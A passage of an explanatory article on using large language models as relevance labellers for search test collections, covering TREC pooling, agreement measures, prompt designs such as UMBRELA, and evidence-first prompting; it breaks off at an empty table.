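# Language models as labellers of passage relevance: quoting evidence first, reliability, and calibration against human judgments

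## Relevance labels and how agreement on them is measured

A relevance label is a grade for how well a piece of text meets the need behind a search query. Search companies and researchers use these labels to compare search engines, and lately also to evaluate systems in which a language model writes an answer from retrieved text. For about sixty years, people assigned the labels by reading each text and following written instructions. Large language models now assign many of them.

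Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, described ways to divide labelling between people and models, from people working unaided, through people accepting or rejecting a model's suggestion, to a model working alone. The attraction of using models is their price, since the paper lists experts as expensive, crowdworkers as cheap and language models as very cheap. It is hard to judge the quality of the cheap labels without first knowing what a label is supposed to record and how well two careful people agree on it.

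A relevance label usually applies to a passage, which is a short piece of a document, or an image of a page, that a search system returns as one unit. A human assessor is a person who labels passages, and a labeller is a language model that does the same job.

### Test collections and pooling

Relevance labels are part of a test collection, which *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes as a fixed set of documents, a set of queries (often with a longer description of what the searcher wants), and a list of labels that link documents to queries. To evaluate a search system, a researcher puts every query through it and saves the ranked lists it returns, which together are called a run. A formula then turns the run and the labels into a score. For instance, precision at 10 is the number of relevant items among the first ten results, divided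 by ten. Once the labels exist, anyone can score a new system in minutes without going back to the assessors.

The design goes back to Cranfield in England, where Cyril Cleverdon's team in the early 1960s collected 1,400 abstracts and 221 questions and had students check every abstract against every question. Checking all of those roughly 309,000 pairs was laborious but possible, and it quickly becomes impossible as collections grow. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, worked with a modern collection of about 8.8 million passages and 43 queries. Checking every pair at two a minute would take more than three million hours.

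The standard solution is pooling, which was made routine by the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST since 1992. Research groups receive the documents and queries and send back their systems' ranked results, called runs. For each query, the organisers merge the top 100 documents from each run (the top 50 in later years), remove duplicates, and sort the pool by document number so that the assessor cannot see how highly any system ranked a document. One assessor, normally the person who wrote the query, then labels the whole pool. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant.

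Judging the pooled documents still takes a lot of time and money. For TREC-8 in 1999, Faggioli and colleagues report 50 queries, 129 participating systems, more than 86,000 pooled documents, over 700 assessor hours and a cost of about 15,000 US dollars. That is roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document. Sanderson gives similar figures for a typical year, about 73,000 judgments and 75 working days, and adds that this was as much labour as the organisers could supply.

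Pools miss some relevant documents. When Donna Harman of NIST had assessors look at ranks 101 to 200 for two early TREC collections, they found 11% more relevant documents in one and 21% more in the other. Missing labels matter mainly if they hurt some systems more than others. Justin Zobel tested for this by removing the relevant documents that only one run had contributed and rescoring that run, and its place in the ranking hardly changed. Sanderson, who recounts both studies, also describes an exception. In one large collection, nearly all the pooled relevant documents contained words from the query's title, and a run that was good at finding relevant documents without those words would have scored badly if it had not contributed to the pool. Slides from CLEF (2020), a European counterpart of TREC, attribute this to pools staying the same size while collections grow. Voorhees concludes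 in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that a small, fair set of labels is better than a large one that may be biased.

### On the topic, containing an answer, supporting an answer

"Relevant" is a slippery word. An assessor may be asking whether a passage is about the subject of the query, whether it contains an answer, or whether it supports some particular answer that a person or a system has already given. These come apart easily. Take a real query from the TREC 2019 set, "is cdg airport in main paris", and suppose that a system has answered: "No, it is about 25 kilometres from the city centre." Now consider this invented passage:

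> Charles de Gaulle is the largest airport in France and the main hub of Air France. It has three terminals, and a free shuttle train runs between them.

The passage is on topic because it is entirely about the airport. It does not answer the query, because it does not say whether the airport is inside or outside Paris. For the same reason, a reader could not use it to check the system's reply. If the passage also included the sentence "The airport lies outside the city, near Roissy", it would answer the query, but it would support only the "no" in the reply and not the figure of 25 kilometres.

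A passage can meet all of these criteria and still be false. Faggioli and colleagues give the example of a page that recommends lemons in reply to "do lemons cure cancer?". The page is on topic, contains an answer, and would fully support a system's answer of "yes". They argue that assessors should still mark it down. This adds another criterion, which the instructions to assessors need to state if it is to be applied.

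Assessors for the older collections mostly judged whether a document was on topic, and the bar was low. TREC's early instructions, which Sanderson quotes, counted a document as relevant "if any piece of it is relevant", however small the piece. *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation* (Järvelin and Kekäläinen, 2002) points out that in practice one pertinent sentence was enough. The rule made sense for its intended user, an intelligence or news analyst who wants everything on a subject, but it suits someone with a quick question much less well.

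Three scales are in common use:

- Yes/no labels, as in the early TREC collections.
- Grades from 0 to 3. In the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track these are non-relevant (0), related (1), highly relevant (2) and perfectly relevant (3).
- Support labels, which grade a passage against a particular answer or sentence: full, partial or no support.

The airport passage would get a 1, because "related" is the grade for text that is on the topic but doesn't answer the query. If the four grades are reduced to yes and no, every passage on the topic is relevant with a cut between 0 and 1, but only passages that contain an answer are relevant with a cut between 1 and 2. Two studies can therefore both report "binary relevance" on the same collection but measure different things.

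### Measures of agreement

Suppose people and a model label the same 100 passages as relevant or not relevant. People mark 30 as relevant, and the model marks 40, including 25 that people also marked. That leaves 5 passages that only people marked as relevant, 15 that only the model did, and 55 that neither did.

| | Model: relevant | Model: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: relevant** | 25 | 5 | 30 |
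| **People: not relevant** | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of passages with the same label from both sides:

raw agreement = (25 + 55) / 100 = 80%

Precision and recall began as measures of search systems. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, defines recall as the probability that a system retrieves a relevant item, and precision as the probability that a retrieved item is relevant. Applied to a labeller, with the human labels as the reference, they become:

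precision = both relevant / model relevant = 25 / 40 = 62.5%

recall = both relevant / people relevant = 25 / 30 = 83%

This model accepts most of the texts that people accept, but it accepts too many texts overall. It accepts 15 that people reject and rejects only 5 that people accept. The raw agreement of 80% does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that some of it comes for free. Imagine that the model still marked 40% of the passages relevant but picked them blindly. It would match people on a "relevant" label 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the time, and on a "not relevant" label 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of the time, for 54% agreement with no skill at all. Cohen's kappa (κ) takes this out:

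κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57

The model's agreement with people is a little over halfway from chance to perfect. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means the two sides agree less often than they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when relevant passages are rare. If people label only 5 of 100 passages relevant, a model that labels every passage irrelevant reaches 95% raw agreement but has a κ of 0.

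κ has its own traps. It depends on the share of relevant passages in the sample, so values from different samples are not strictly comparable. On a 0 to 3 scale the plain version also treats a 2 against a 3 as just as bad as a 0 against a 3. Many older studies avoid κ and report overlap, meaning the passages that every assessor marks relevant divided by those that at least one does. In the example that is 25 out of 45, or 56%.

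All of these measures concern single passages. People who build search engines usually care about something else, namely whether the labels put the better system on top. Kendall's tau (τ) measures this. Score a group of runs with one set of labels and rank them, do the same with the other set of labels, and then go through every pair of runs. With C pairs in the same order in both rankings, D pairs in opposite order, and n runs in all:

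τ = 2(C − D) / (n(n − 1))

Ten runs make 45 pairs. If two neighbours in the ranking swap places, one pair is reversed and τ is 0.96. If the best and worst runs swap places, 17 pairs are reversed and τ is 0.24. When there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs are reversed.

Researchers commonly treat two rankings of systems as equivalent when the Kendall's τ between them is at least 0.9. Sanderson has reservations about this convention. Runs whose scores are far apart give a high τ almost automatically, and a swap among the worst systems counts as much as a swap among the best, which are usually the ones people care about.

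### How far people agree with each other

The human column in the table above looks like the truth. It is really one reading of the query among several.

Saracevic recounts a test, published in 1956, in which two groups with rival indexing systems each searched 15,000 documents for 98 requests and then judged the results. The groups could not agree on which results were relevant. Even after each group had reviewed the other's choices and accepted some of them, the rate of agreement was 30.9%, and the comparison failed. Test builders concluded that they should rely on one assessor per query, which avoided disputes over the labels even though people still disagreed about relevance.

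Saracevic reviewed nearly all the later studies and found that overlap between different groups of people is around 30%. Experts under laboratory conditions can reach 80%, and each extra assessor lowers the overlap. He offers these findings as hypotheses because hardly any two of the studies measured agreement in the same way. Individual assessors are not very consistent either. In a 1964 experiment, 46 technical professionals judged reports for relevance to their own interests. When they repeated the task a month later, agreement with their earlier judgments was 54% for full documents.

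Part of this disagreement comes from how strict assessors are. Sormunen (2002), in *Liberal relevance criteria of TREC*, had documents for 38 TREC queries judged again on a four-point scale that separated texts rich in information from marginal ones. About half of the relevant documents were marginal. Saracevic reports that the new assessors rejected 25% of the documents that TREC assessors had marked relevant and called 36% marginal, but promoted only 1% of those that TREC assessors had rejected. (The two accounts fit if the half refers to the documents that the new assessors still accepted, since 36 out of 75 is 48%.) The two groups readily agreed on which documents were useless, but disagreed about how relevant a document had to be to count as "relevant".

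The rest of the disagreement comes largely from the queries. Older TREC queries came with a paragraph describing what the searcher would accept, but many modern ones are just the few words someone typed. Parry and colleagues had eight information retrieval academics relabel passages from the TREC 2019 collection, two people to a query, and write down what they thought the searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who was worried about the future. The other rejected nearly every passage, having imagined a medically trained reader who needed only the link between the two conditions. On the airport query, both annotators wanted a distance or a travel time for the top grade, but one accepted passages that only placed the airport somewhere near Paris and the other mostly did not.

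Agreement in that study was low. The κ between the original TREC labels and the new ones ranged from 0.11 to 0.19 on the four grades, and from 0.28 to 0.31 after the grades were reduced to yes and no. The new annotators agreed somewhat better with each other, with a κ of 0.34 to 0.47 on yes/no labels.

By comparison, the κ of 0.57 in the worked example looks respectable. We cannot reasonably expect a model to match an assessor more closely than a second competent assessor would, so the standard for a labeller is how well people agree with each other on the same passages. Parry and colleagues left out most of the passages that TREC had rejected because they expected people to agree about those, and a sample with more easy rejections could have given a different κ.

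A single assessor can also judge passages differently from other experts. In *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026) gave three search experts 22 query–passage pairs on which the TREC assessor and a group of language models had differed sharply. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like κ. The experts agreed well with each other (0.67 to 0.82) and disagreed systematically with the TREC assessor (−0.55 to −0.77). This shows that a mismatch with the official label is not always the model's mistake, though not how often this happens, because the pairs were chosen for being contentious.

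### Why rankings of systems mostly survive

In 1968, Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton tested whether disagreement between assessors changes how search methods rank. They used 48 queries, 1,268 abstracts and two sets of assessors whose relevance labels overlapped by 30%. The three search methods came out in the same order with either set of labels. According to Sanderson, they attributed this to assessors disagreeing mostly about documents far down the list. Documents near the top, which mostly determine the scores, tend to resemble the query closely and are easier to judge.

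Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. For TREC-4, according to a slide from NIST, each query had a primary assessor and two secondary ones, drawn from 14 people. The secondary assessors relabelled up to 200 relevant and 200 non-relevant documents per query. Overlap among all three was again about 30%. Picking one of the three assessors for each query gives a complete and equally legitimate set of labels, so Voorhees could rank the 33 systems under many such sets. The rankings barely changed. Another NIST slide gives a mean τ of 0.938, which for 33 systems means about 16 reversed pairs out of 528. Parry and colleagues list 0.890 for the same work, which would still leave more than 94% of pairs in order. In a second experiment, on TREC-6 with assessors from the University of Waterloo,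 overlap was 33% and the rankings again barely changed.

The scores themselves did change, because a stricter assessor lowers every system's score. Voorhees states that a system's absolute score means little and that only comparisons within one collection are meaningful.

The result largely held on the 2019 collection, where Parry and colleagues found a τ of about 0.90 even though passages averaged 30 words, compared with 550 for the older documents, and κ on the four grades was not far above chance. However, some systems built on large language models, or trained on their output, moved a good deal in the ranking when the labels changed, and several of these were among the strongest. Results can also vary by query. A 1992 study that Saracevic reviews found stable results over 100 queries together but many differences on individual ones. He also describes a 2001 experiment in which the systems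 best at finding highly relevant pages were not the ones best at finding generally relevant pages. Sormunen's marginal documents imply the same ranking problem. Changing the threshold for "relevant" can change which system ranks first, even though replacing one assessor with another under the same instructions may have little effect.

The choice of assessors can also affect how systems are ranked. Sanderson reports a comparison by Peter Bailey and colleagues of three groups: people with intimate knowledge of the material, other subject experts, and non-experts who were taking part in the evaluation. The two expert groups ranked the systems similarly, but the non-experts produced a different ranking.

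Averaging over many queries probably explains much of the stability, but it reduces only errors that point in different directions. One assessor's unusual reading of one query has little effect when averaged with the other 49 queries, most of which other people judged. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the assessors share. TREC-4 had 14 assessors, each with different tendencies, whereas a single language model that labels a whole collection has the same tendencies on every query.

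## How a language model is instructed to label a passage

A labeller's tendencies come partly from the model and partly from the prompt, the text that the model receives with each passage. The prompt replaces the guidelines and training that a human assessor gets, but is much shorter. Google trains its human raters with more than 170 pages of guidelines, as Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*. Most of the prompts below would fit on one page.

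### One labelling call

A program inserts one query and one passage into a template, sends the text to the model and extracts a grade from the reply. It repeats this separately for each passage, so the model labels each one without access to the others, whereas a human assessor works through a whole pool. TREC's instructions advise assessors on staying consistent, but Thomas and colleagues dropped this advice from their prompt because it did not apply to a model.

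Their template grew out of work on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It has four parts:

1. The task and the grades. A page gets a 2 if it is mainly about the topic or has vital information on it, a 1 if someone writing a report on the topic would use anything in it, and a 0 otherwise.
2. The query and the page, with marker lines around the page's text. A fuller statement of what the searcher wants can go here too.
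3. The steps to follow. The model considers what the searcher probably intended, scores how well the page matches that intent (M) and how trustworthy it is (T), and then gives an overall score (O).
4. The output format, with a short example. The model must return only scores, in a notation called JSON that programs can read easily.

A template can also include a few passages with their correct grades. Thomas and colleagues left such examples out, partly because TREC documents are long. It is not clear that examples would have helped much. In a 2024 challenge called LLMJudge, eight teams produced 42 sets of labels for the same roughly 4,400 query–passage pairs, drawn from 25 queries. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) lists two entries that used OpenAI's GPT-4o with closely related prompts. Agreement with the human grades was κ = 0.277 for the entry with examples and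 0.286 for the one without. Different teams built them, so this is only a rough comparison.

The last step is parsing, in which a program looks for the grade in the place specified by the prompt. This sometimes fails because the model has written a sentence or broken the notation. Thomas and colleagues dropped such replies, which made up 90 out of 96,000. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, ran the best Bing prompt on 11 open models and 3,000 query–document pairs. Ten of the models produced between 0 and 43 errors each. The other produced 1,515 and had a κ of 0.24, compared with 0.63 or more for the rest. Keller and colleagues had not used guided decoding, which restricts a model to replies in the right format.

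Dropping a reply that can't be parsed can effectively give the passage a grade of 0, because unlabelled passages count as not relevant. If parsing fails more often on very long passages, for example, systems that return those passages will score lower than they should.

### From the Bing prompt to UMBRELA

Thomas and colleagues tested 32 versions of their template by switching five optional parts on and off. They had an in-house version of GPT-4 give yes/no labels to 3,000 pairs from a 2004 TREC collection, then compared these labels with those of the TREC assessors. κ ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across the versions. Scoring M and T as well as overall relevance raised κ by 0.21 on average, by far the largest gain. Adding TREC's paragraph on which documents count as relevant raised it by 0.06, and adding TREC's short description of the query raised it by only 0.01.

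Two popular techniques lowered κ on average. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater reduced it by 0.04, and having it imagine five raters in one reply reduced it by 0.13. Rewording the prompt also changed κ, so these averages are better evidence than any single version's score. The absolute values would not carry over to an ordinary pool, because two thirds of the sampled documents were relevant, compared with about 6% of all the documents that TREC had labelled for that collection.

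Since late 2022, Bing has used models alongside expert human labellers for most of its offline measurements. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the models cost a twentieth as much as typical crowdworkers. They released no reusable software, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built an open reproduction, *UMBRELA*. It uses the 0 to 3 grades of TREC's Deep Learning tracks, and TREC adopted it for its 2024 track on systems that write answers from retrieved text.

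*Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment* (Schnabel, Trippas and colleagues, 2025) reprints the full UMBRELA prompt, which begins by defining the grades. A passage graded 0 has nothing to do with the query, and a 1 seems related but does not answer it. A 2 has some answer, which may be unclear or buried in other text. A 3 is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. A paragraph headed "Important Instruction" then defines the grades again by topic. A 1 is somewhat related to the topic, a 2 has something very important on it plus extra information, and a 3 "only and entirely refers to the topic".

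These two definitions can conflict, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them. For example, the invented airport passage in the previous section is a 1 under the first definition but could be a 3 under the second, if the model takes the airport to be the topic.

The UMBRELA prompt presents the query and the passage, then the steps from Bing, including M and T, and then an instruction to return the final score without any reasoning. In the Bing format, the model writes M, then T, then O. Because a language model writes its reply from left to right, it already has the first two scores when it writes the third. The UMBRELA format includes only the final score, and Schnabel and colleagues describe replies of a single character. Unless the model reasons before it replies, as many newer ones do, it has no written M or T to build on. UMBRELA may therefore lose part of what made the Bing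 prompt work.

### Counting sub-topics

UMBRELA's grades suit short questions with one answer. The 2025 edition of TREC's Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) track used multi-part requests of two or three sentences. One request covers pay, inclusion, culture and business in sport, as well as how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports. Hardly any passage addresses all of these topics.

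*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers split each request into at most ten sub-topics. A small model drafted the list, a larger one refined it, and people reviewed it and edited it where necessary. The sport request became nine sub-topics, such as "Athlete compensation issues" and "Inclusion in sports". The labeller receives the request, the list and the passage, and grades the passage by counting the sub-topics it covers.

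| Grade | UMBRELA | TREC 2025 RAG track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with the query | Nothing to do with the request |
| 1 | Related, but no answer | Related, but covers no sub-topic |
| 2 | Some answer, unclear or buried | Covers one sub-topic in detail |
| 3 | Dedicated to the query, exact answer | Covers two or three in detail |
| 4 | (not used) | Covers four or more in detail |

The same number means different things on the two scales. The TREC 2025 prompt gives a 2 to a passage that deals perfectly with athletes' pay and nothing else. UMBRELA would give that passage a 3 if athletes' pay were the whole query.

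Under the TREC 2025 prompt, the model must not count a brief mention of a sub-topic, and it must take off one grade for some irrelevant material or two for a lot. The human assessors' scale, as the overview describes it, has no such deduction. One of the overview's examples is a passage on sport and society that ends with an advertisement for an essay-writing service. Its label is 2 because it covers one sub-topic, but a model that applied the deduction strictly would give it a 1.

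The prompt ends with an instruction to give only the score, so an auditor can't check which sub-topics the model counted. If the model also listed them, or gave a quotation for each, the count would be easy to verify.

### Writing down the need

Many modern queries lack a description. Keller and colleagues had models write one for each query in the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, along with a paragraph on what should count as relevant. Four open models then labelled the passages with and without the added text.

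The models marked fewer passages as relevant when they had the full description of the need as well as the query. For the 2019 queries, the share fell from 70.7% to 59.8%, against 44.3% for TREC's assessors. (These shares seem to count every grade above 0, judging by the assessors' figure.) For the 2020 queries, it fell from 63.4% to 51.0%, against 31.7% for the assessors. In both years, adding the description removed about two fifths of the models' excess over the assessors. The four models also agreed more with each other. Fleiss' kappa, a measure related to κ for more than two labellers, rose from 0.39 to 0.43 for 2019 and from 0.43 to 0.49 for 2020.

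For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, agreement with people on the four grades was κ = 0.41 with the bare 2019 queries. It fell to 0.37 with a description written from the query alone, and rose to 0.46 when the model writing the description had also seen one relevant and one irrelevant passage. A description narrows the query to one reading, and a model that has seen only the query may pick the wrong one. A couple of labelled passages show which reading the assessor had in mind.

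Descriptions written by people worked even better where they existed. On the 2004 collection, gpt-oss-120b reached a κ of 0.56 with TREC's own descriptions and at most 0.44 with substitutes.

### Grading separate criteria

The M and T scores were the most helpful part of the Bing prompt. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, extended the idea by using a separate call for each criterion. The model grades a passage from 0 to 3 on exactness (how precisely it answers the query), topicality (whether it is about the whole query and not just one word of it), coverage (how much of the passage is about the query) and contextual fit (whether it gives useful background). In a fifth call, the model receives the query, the passage and the four grades, and chooses a label. A simpler version replaces the fifth call with the sum of the grades: 10 to 12 points is labelled 3,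 7 to 9 is 2, 5 or 6 is 1, and anything lower is 0.

One of their queries is "Do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked?" A passage about overcooked lobster tails turning chewy scored 1 for exactness and 2 for each of the other three criteria, for a total of 7, which gives a label of 2. A passage comparing the texture of tail, claw and knuckle scored 2 for topicality and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 5, which gives a label of 1. The fifth call and the human assessors produced the same two labels.

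We can test whether the extra calls help by comparing the same model with and without them, because Farzi and Dietz had already run the unchanged UMBRELA prompt on several other models for *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025). The table gives Kendall's τ between the system rankings based on model labels and those based on human labels, with systems scored on their top ten results.

| Model | Method | LLMJudge (TREC 2023) | TREC 2020 | TREC 2019 |
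|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | Criteria | 0.924 | 0.867 | 0.923 |
| | UMBRELA | 0.868 | 0.717 | 0.862 |
| Llama-3-8B | Criteria | 0.952 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| | UMBRELA | 0.931 | 0.870 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Criteria | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.856 |
| | UMBRELA | 0.946 | 0.911 | 0.869 |

FLAN-T5-large, by far the smallest of the three, gains a lot. The other two gain a little on two collections and lose a little on the third. Labelling with Llama-3-8B also took about 5.4 times as long. Combining the criteria is probably not what helps. On the 2020 collection, Llama-3-8B did better with contextual fit as the only criterion (0.911) than with all four (0.871).

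As with human assessors, system rankings can be accurate even when agreement on single passages is low. In the LLMJudge challenge, the criteria method had the second-highest τ of all 42 entries, 0.948, but a κ of only 0.18. The UMBRELA prompt with GPT-4o had the highest κ, 0.286, and a lower τ of 0.901. Farzi and Dietz found that when their labels were off by two grades or more, 92% were too high. Labels that are too high don't change the ranking if they raise every system's score by about the same amount.

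Criteria can also be specific to each query, much like the TREC 2025 sub-topics. One LLMJudge entry graded passages by how many of ten key facts they contained, and its κ of 0.06 was the lowest in the challenge. It used FLAN-T5-large to check for the facts, so the low score may be due more to the model than to the method.

### Filtering before grading

Most passages in a pool are irrelevant. Assessors gave a 0 to 62% of the passages in the TREC 2023 Deep Learning collection. Schnabel and colleagues therefore used one call to ask whether a passage had anything to do with the query, and a second to grade only those that passed. They tried GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini. The two-stage rows below use the ordinary UMBRELA prompt for the second call. Prices are in US dollars per million input tokens (word fragments).

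| Filter, then grader | κ, four grades | Krippendorff's alpha | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, GPT-4o | 0.296 | 0.408 | 5.00 |
| None, mini | 0.254 | 0.359 | 0.15 |
| Mini, then mini | 0.281 | 0.425 | 0.21 |
| Mini, then GPT-4o | 0.295 | 0.446 | 2.05 |

The price depends on how much the filter rejects:

price = price of filter + price of grader × (1 − share rejected)

If GPT-4o mini rejects 62% of passages and GPT-4o labels only the rest, the total cost is 0.15 + 5.00 × 0.38 = 2.05 dollars, about 40% of the cost of using GPT-4o on every passage.

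The pipelines "outperform GPT-4o", as the paper's title has it, on alpha, but none of them beats GPT-4o alone on four-grade κ. In this study, alpha penalises a 0 in place of a 3 more than a 2 in place of a 3, so the filter seems to make errors smaller but not rarer. The second call can correct a wrong acceptance if its scale still includes a 0, but it can't correct a wrong rejection because it only receives passages that the first call accepted.

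### Comparing passages in pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two passages is better than to grade either one. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, gave GPT-4o a query and two passages and asked which was more relevant. They then repeated the question with the passages swapped, since a model may favour whichever comes first. If the two answers disagreed, they counted the pair as a tie. A passage's score was the number of comparisons it won.

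The drawback of comparing passages in pairs is the number of calls. A hundred passages make 4,950 pairs. Arabzadeh and Clarke sampled fewer than seven pairs per passage, but with two calls per pair, a hundred passages would still need up to 1,400 calls, compared with 100 for grading.

For pairs in which people had given one passage the query's top grade and the other a 0, the pairwise scores put the better passage first 91% of the time, averaged over four datasets, compared with 79% for UMBRELA. Part of this gap comes from ties, because UMBRELA has only four grades and often gives two passages the same one, which the comparison does not count as agreement.

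The advantage disappeared when Arabzadeh and Clarke ranked search systems. Pairwise labels gave a τ of 0.91, 0.85 and 0.82 on the 2019, 2020 and 2021 tracks, while UMBRELA gave 0.92, 0.89 and 0.89. A plain yes/no prompt beat both methods on the 2020 and 2021 tracks. Pairwise scores also only compare passages with each other, so if none of the passages answers the query, some will still win most of their comparisons.

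### Panels of models

Several labellers can share the work, as several human assessors do. In the Bing experiments, asking one model to simulate five raters in a single reply lowered κ, but the five scores were not independent. The TREC 2025 organisers gave the sub-topic prompt to a panel of five separate models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Thinking 32B and two sizes of GPT-OSS. According to their overview, the panel ranked whole runs much as the human assessors did, with more scatter on individual requests. The comparison covers the 22 requests that people had labelled and does not show how much the panel improved on its best member.

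The LLMJudge entries give a better idea of what combining grades can do. One team ran nine prompts on two sizes of Llama 3 and averaged the grades. This gave a higher τ than the team's single GPT-4o prompt (0.927 against 0.879) but a slightly lower κ (0.245 against 0.263). Another team tried to curb generous grading by running GPT-4o with two versions of the UMBRELA prompt and keeping the lower grade. This gave a τ of 0.871, lower than either version alone (0.901 and 0.887).

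### Labelling page images

Search systems for reports, brochures and scanned documents often return a whole page as an image. A transcript can lose the page's charts, table structure and layout. The labelling call is the same as for text, except that the image replaces the passage.

MultiDocR is a test collection of this kind, which Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *DocRetriever*. It has 2,581 questions about 313 documents that average 65 pages each, or roughly 20,000 pages in all. About 60% of the evidence for the answers is in text, and the rest is mostly in images and tables. Grading every page for every question would take more than 50 million calls, so the labelling has three stages. A search model called ColQwen picks 50 candidate pages for each question. A second model, Jina-Reranker-m0, narrows them down to 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro then grades those 30 on a five-level scale,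 on which 1 is the best:

- Level 1: the page fully answers the question.
- Level 2: it answers part of the question.
- Level 3: it is related but has no direct evidence, so an answer would need a risky inference.
- Level 4: it is on the topic but has nothing useful.
- Level 5: it has no meaningful connection to the question.

Levels 3 and 4 separate cases that UMBRELA groups under the label 1. The distinction is useful for charts and tables, where a reader can often work out an answer that the page does not state.

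The earlier collection that MultiDocR builds on listed an average of 2.35 relevant pages per question, and the new labels raised the average to 3.94. Hu and colleagues argue that the older labels missed pages because documents repeat the same information in several places.

The narrowing may introduce its own bias, because a page that ColQwen misses never reaches Gemini and cannot earn a good grade, however well it answers the question. Hu and colleagues use the labels to compare search systems, and the best of their first-stage systems is built on ColQwen. TREC reduces this risk by pooling results from many research groups, whereas the candidates here all come from one system.

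## Why ask for the supporting sentence before the verdict

With UMBRELA and similar prompts, the labeller returns only a score, so nobody can tell which part of the passage the score is based on. One remedy is evidence-first prompting, in which the labeller copies out the sentence that answers the query, or states that there is none, before giving its verdict. In verdict-first prompting, the labeller does the same two things in the opposite order.

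### How the order can change the label

A model writes one token at a time and can't change earlier ones, so a quotation can influence the verdict only if it comes first, just as the first two scores in the Bing prompt can influence the third. If the verdict comes first, the model can only look for a sentence that fits it.

Reading the bar as "given", the probability of a verdict is:

verdict first: p(verdict | query, passage)

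evidence first: p(verdict | query, passage, quote)

Having the model first write out the sentence that matters most is meant to help it judge the passage more accurately, even though the quote adds no information that isn't already in the passage.

The catch is that the model picks the quote itself, and a bad quote passes its error on to the verdict. Let g be the share of passages for which the model quotes the right sentence or correctly reports that there is none. Let a be the accuracy of its verdicts after a good quote, and b their accuracy after a bad one. Then:

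accuracy = g × a + (1 − g) × b

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's verdicts are right 95% of the time after a good quote (a), 40% after a bad one (b), and 88% when it gives the verdict first. If 90% of its quotes are good, quoting first raises accuracy slightly, to 89.5%. If only 80% are good, quoting first lowers accuracy to 84%. The two methods are equally accurate when about 87% of the quotes are good.

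In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) found that wrong labels and wrong quotes tended to occur together, although a difficult text could cause both.

Evidence chosen to fit an answer can also be incomplete. *TRACE* (2026), a system that answers questions from scientific papers, originally tied its evidence to the answer. This evidence looked precise but left out other valid support, so *TRACE* switched to searching for evidence independently of the answer.

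### A bridge that opened and collapsed in the same year

Suppose the query is "when did the tacoma narrows bridge open", and a search system returns two passages, both invented here. Passage A:

> The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in November 1940, when strong winds twisted its deck until it broke. Engineering courses still use film of the collapse.

Passage B:

> The Tacoma Narrows Bridge crossed a strait in Washington State. It opened to traffic on 1 July 1940.

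Passage A has the right bridge, a date, and even the right year, but it doesn't say when the bridge opened. A verdict-first prompt might read:

> Does the passage answer the query? Write yes or no. Then copy the sentence that supports your verdict, or write "no supporting sentence".

The evidence-first version swaps the steps:

> Copy the sentence that answers the query, or write "no supporting sentence". Then write yes or no: does the passage answer the query?

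These are possible replies:

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | Yes. "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in November 1940, when…" | Yes. "It opened to traffic on 1 July 1940." |
| Evidence first | No supporting sentence. No. | "It opened to traffic on 1 July 1940." Yes. |

Evidence-first prompting might prevent errors like the verdict-first reply to passage A, where the model writes "yes" because the passage broadly matches the query and then quotes the nearest thing to an answer. If the model has to quote first, it must look for an opening date before giving a verdict. A capable model will probably get passage A right with either prompt, and a model asked for evidence first could still quote the collapse sentence and accept it because it contains a date.

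Asking for the verdict first can also produce the opposite error. Elbakian and Carton gave GPT-4 a scientific abstract and the claim that gene expression barely varies across genetically identical cells. Asked for its verdict first, GPT-4 replied that the abstract had no information on the claim, then returned an empty list of evidence, the only list consistent with that verdict. But the abstract's first sentence contradicted the claim, and GPT-4 gave the correct verdict when shown that sentence alone.

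### People who quoted their evidence

Researchers tried this kind of instruction on people first. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge the relevance of 700 web pages to TREC queries. Some workers gave only a label, while others also pasted a supporting excerpt of two or three sentences. If the page's text did not support their label, as on pages that were mostly images, they typed a fixed phrase instead. This happened about 10% of the time.

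| | Label only | Label and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
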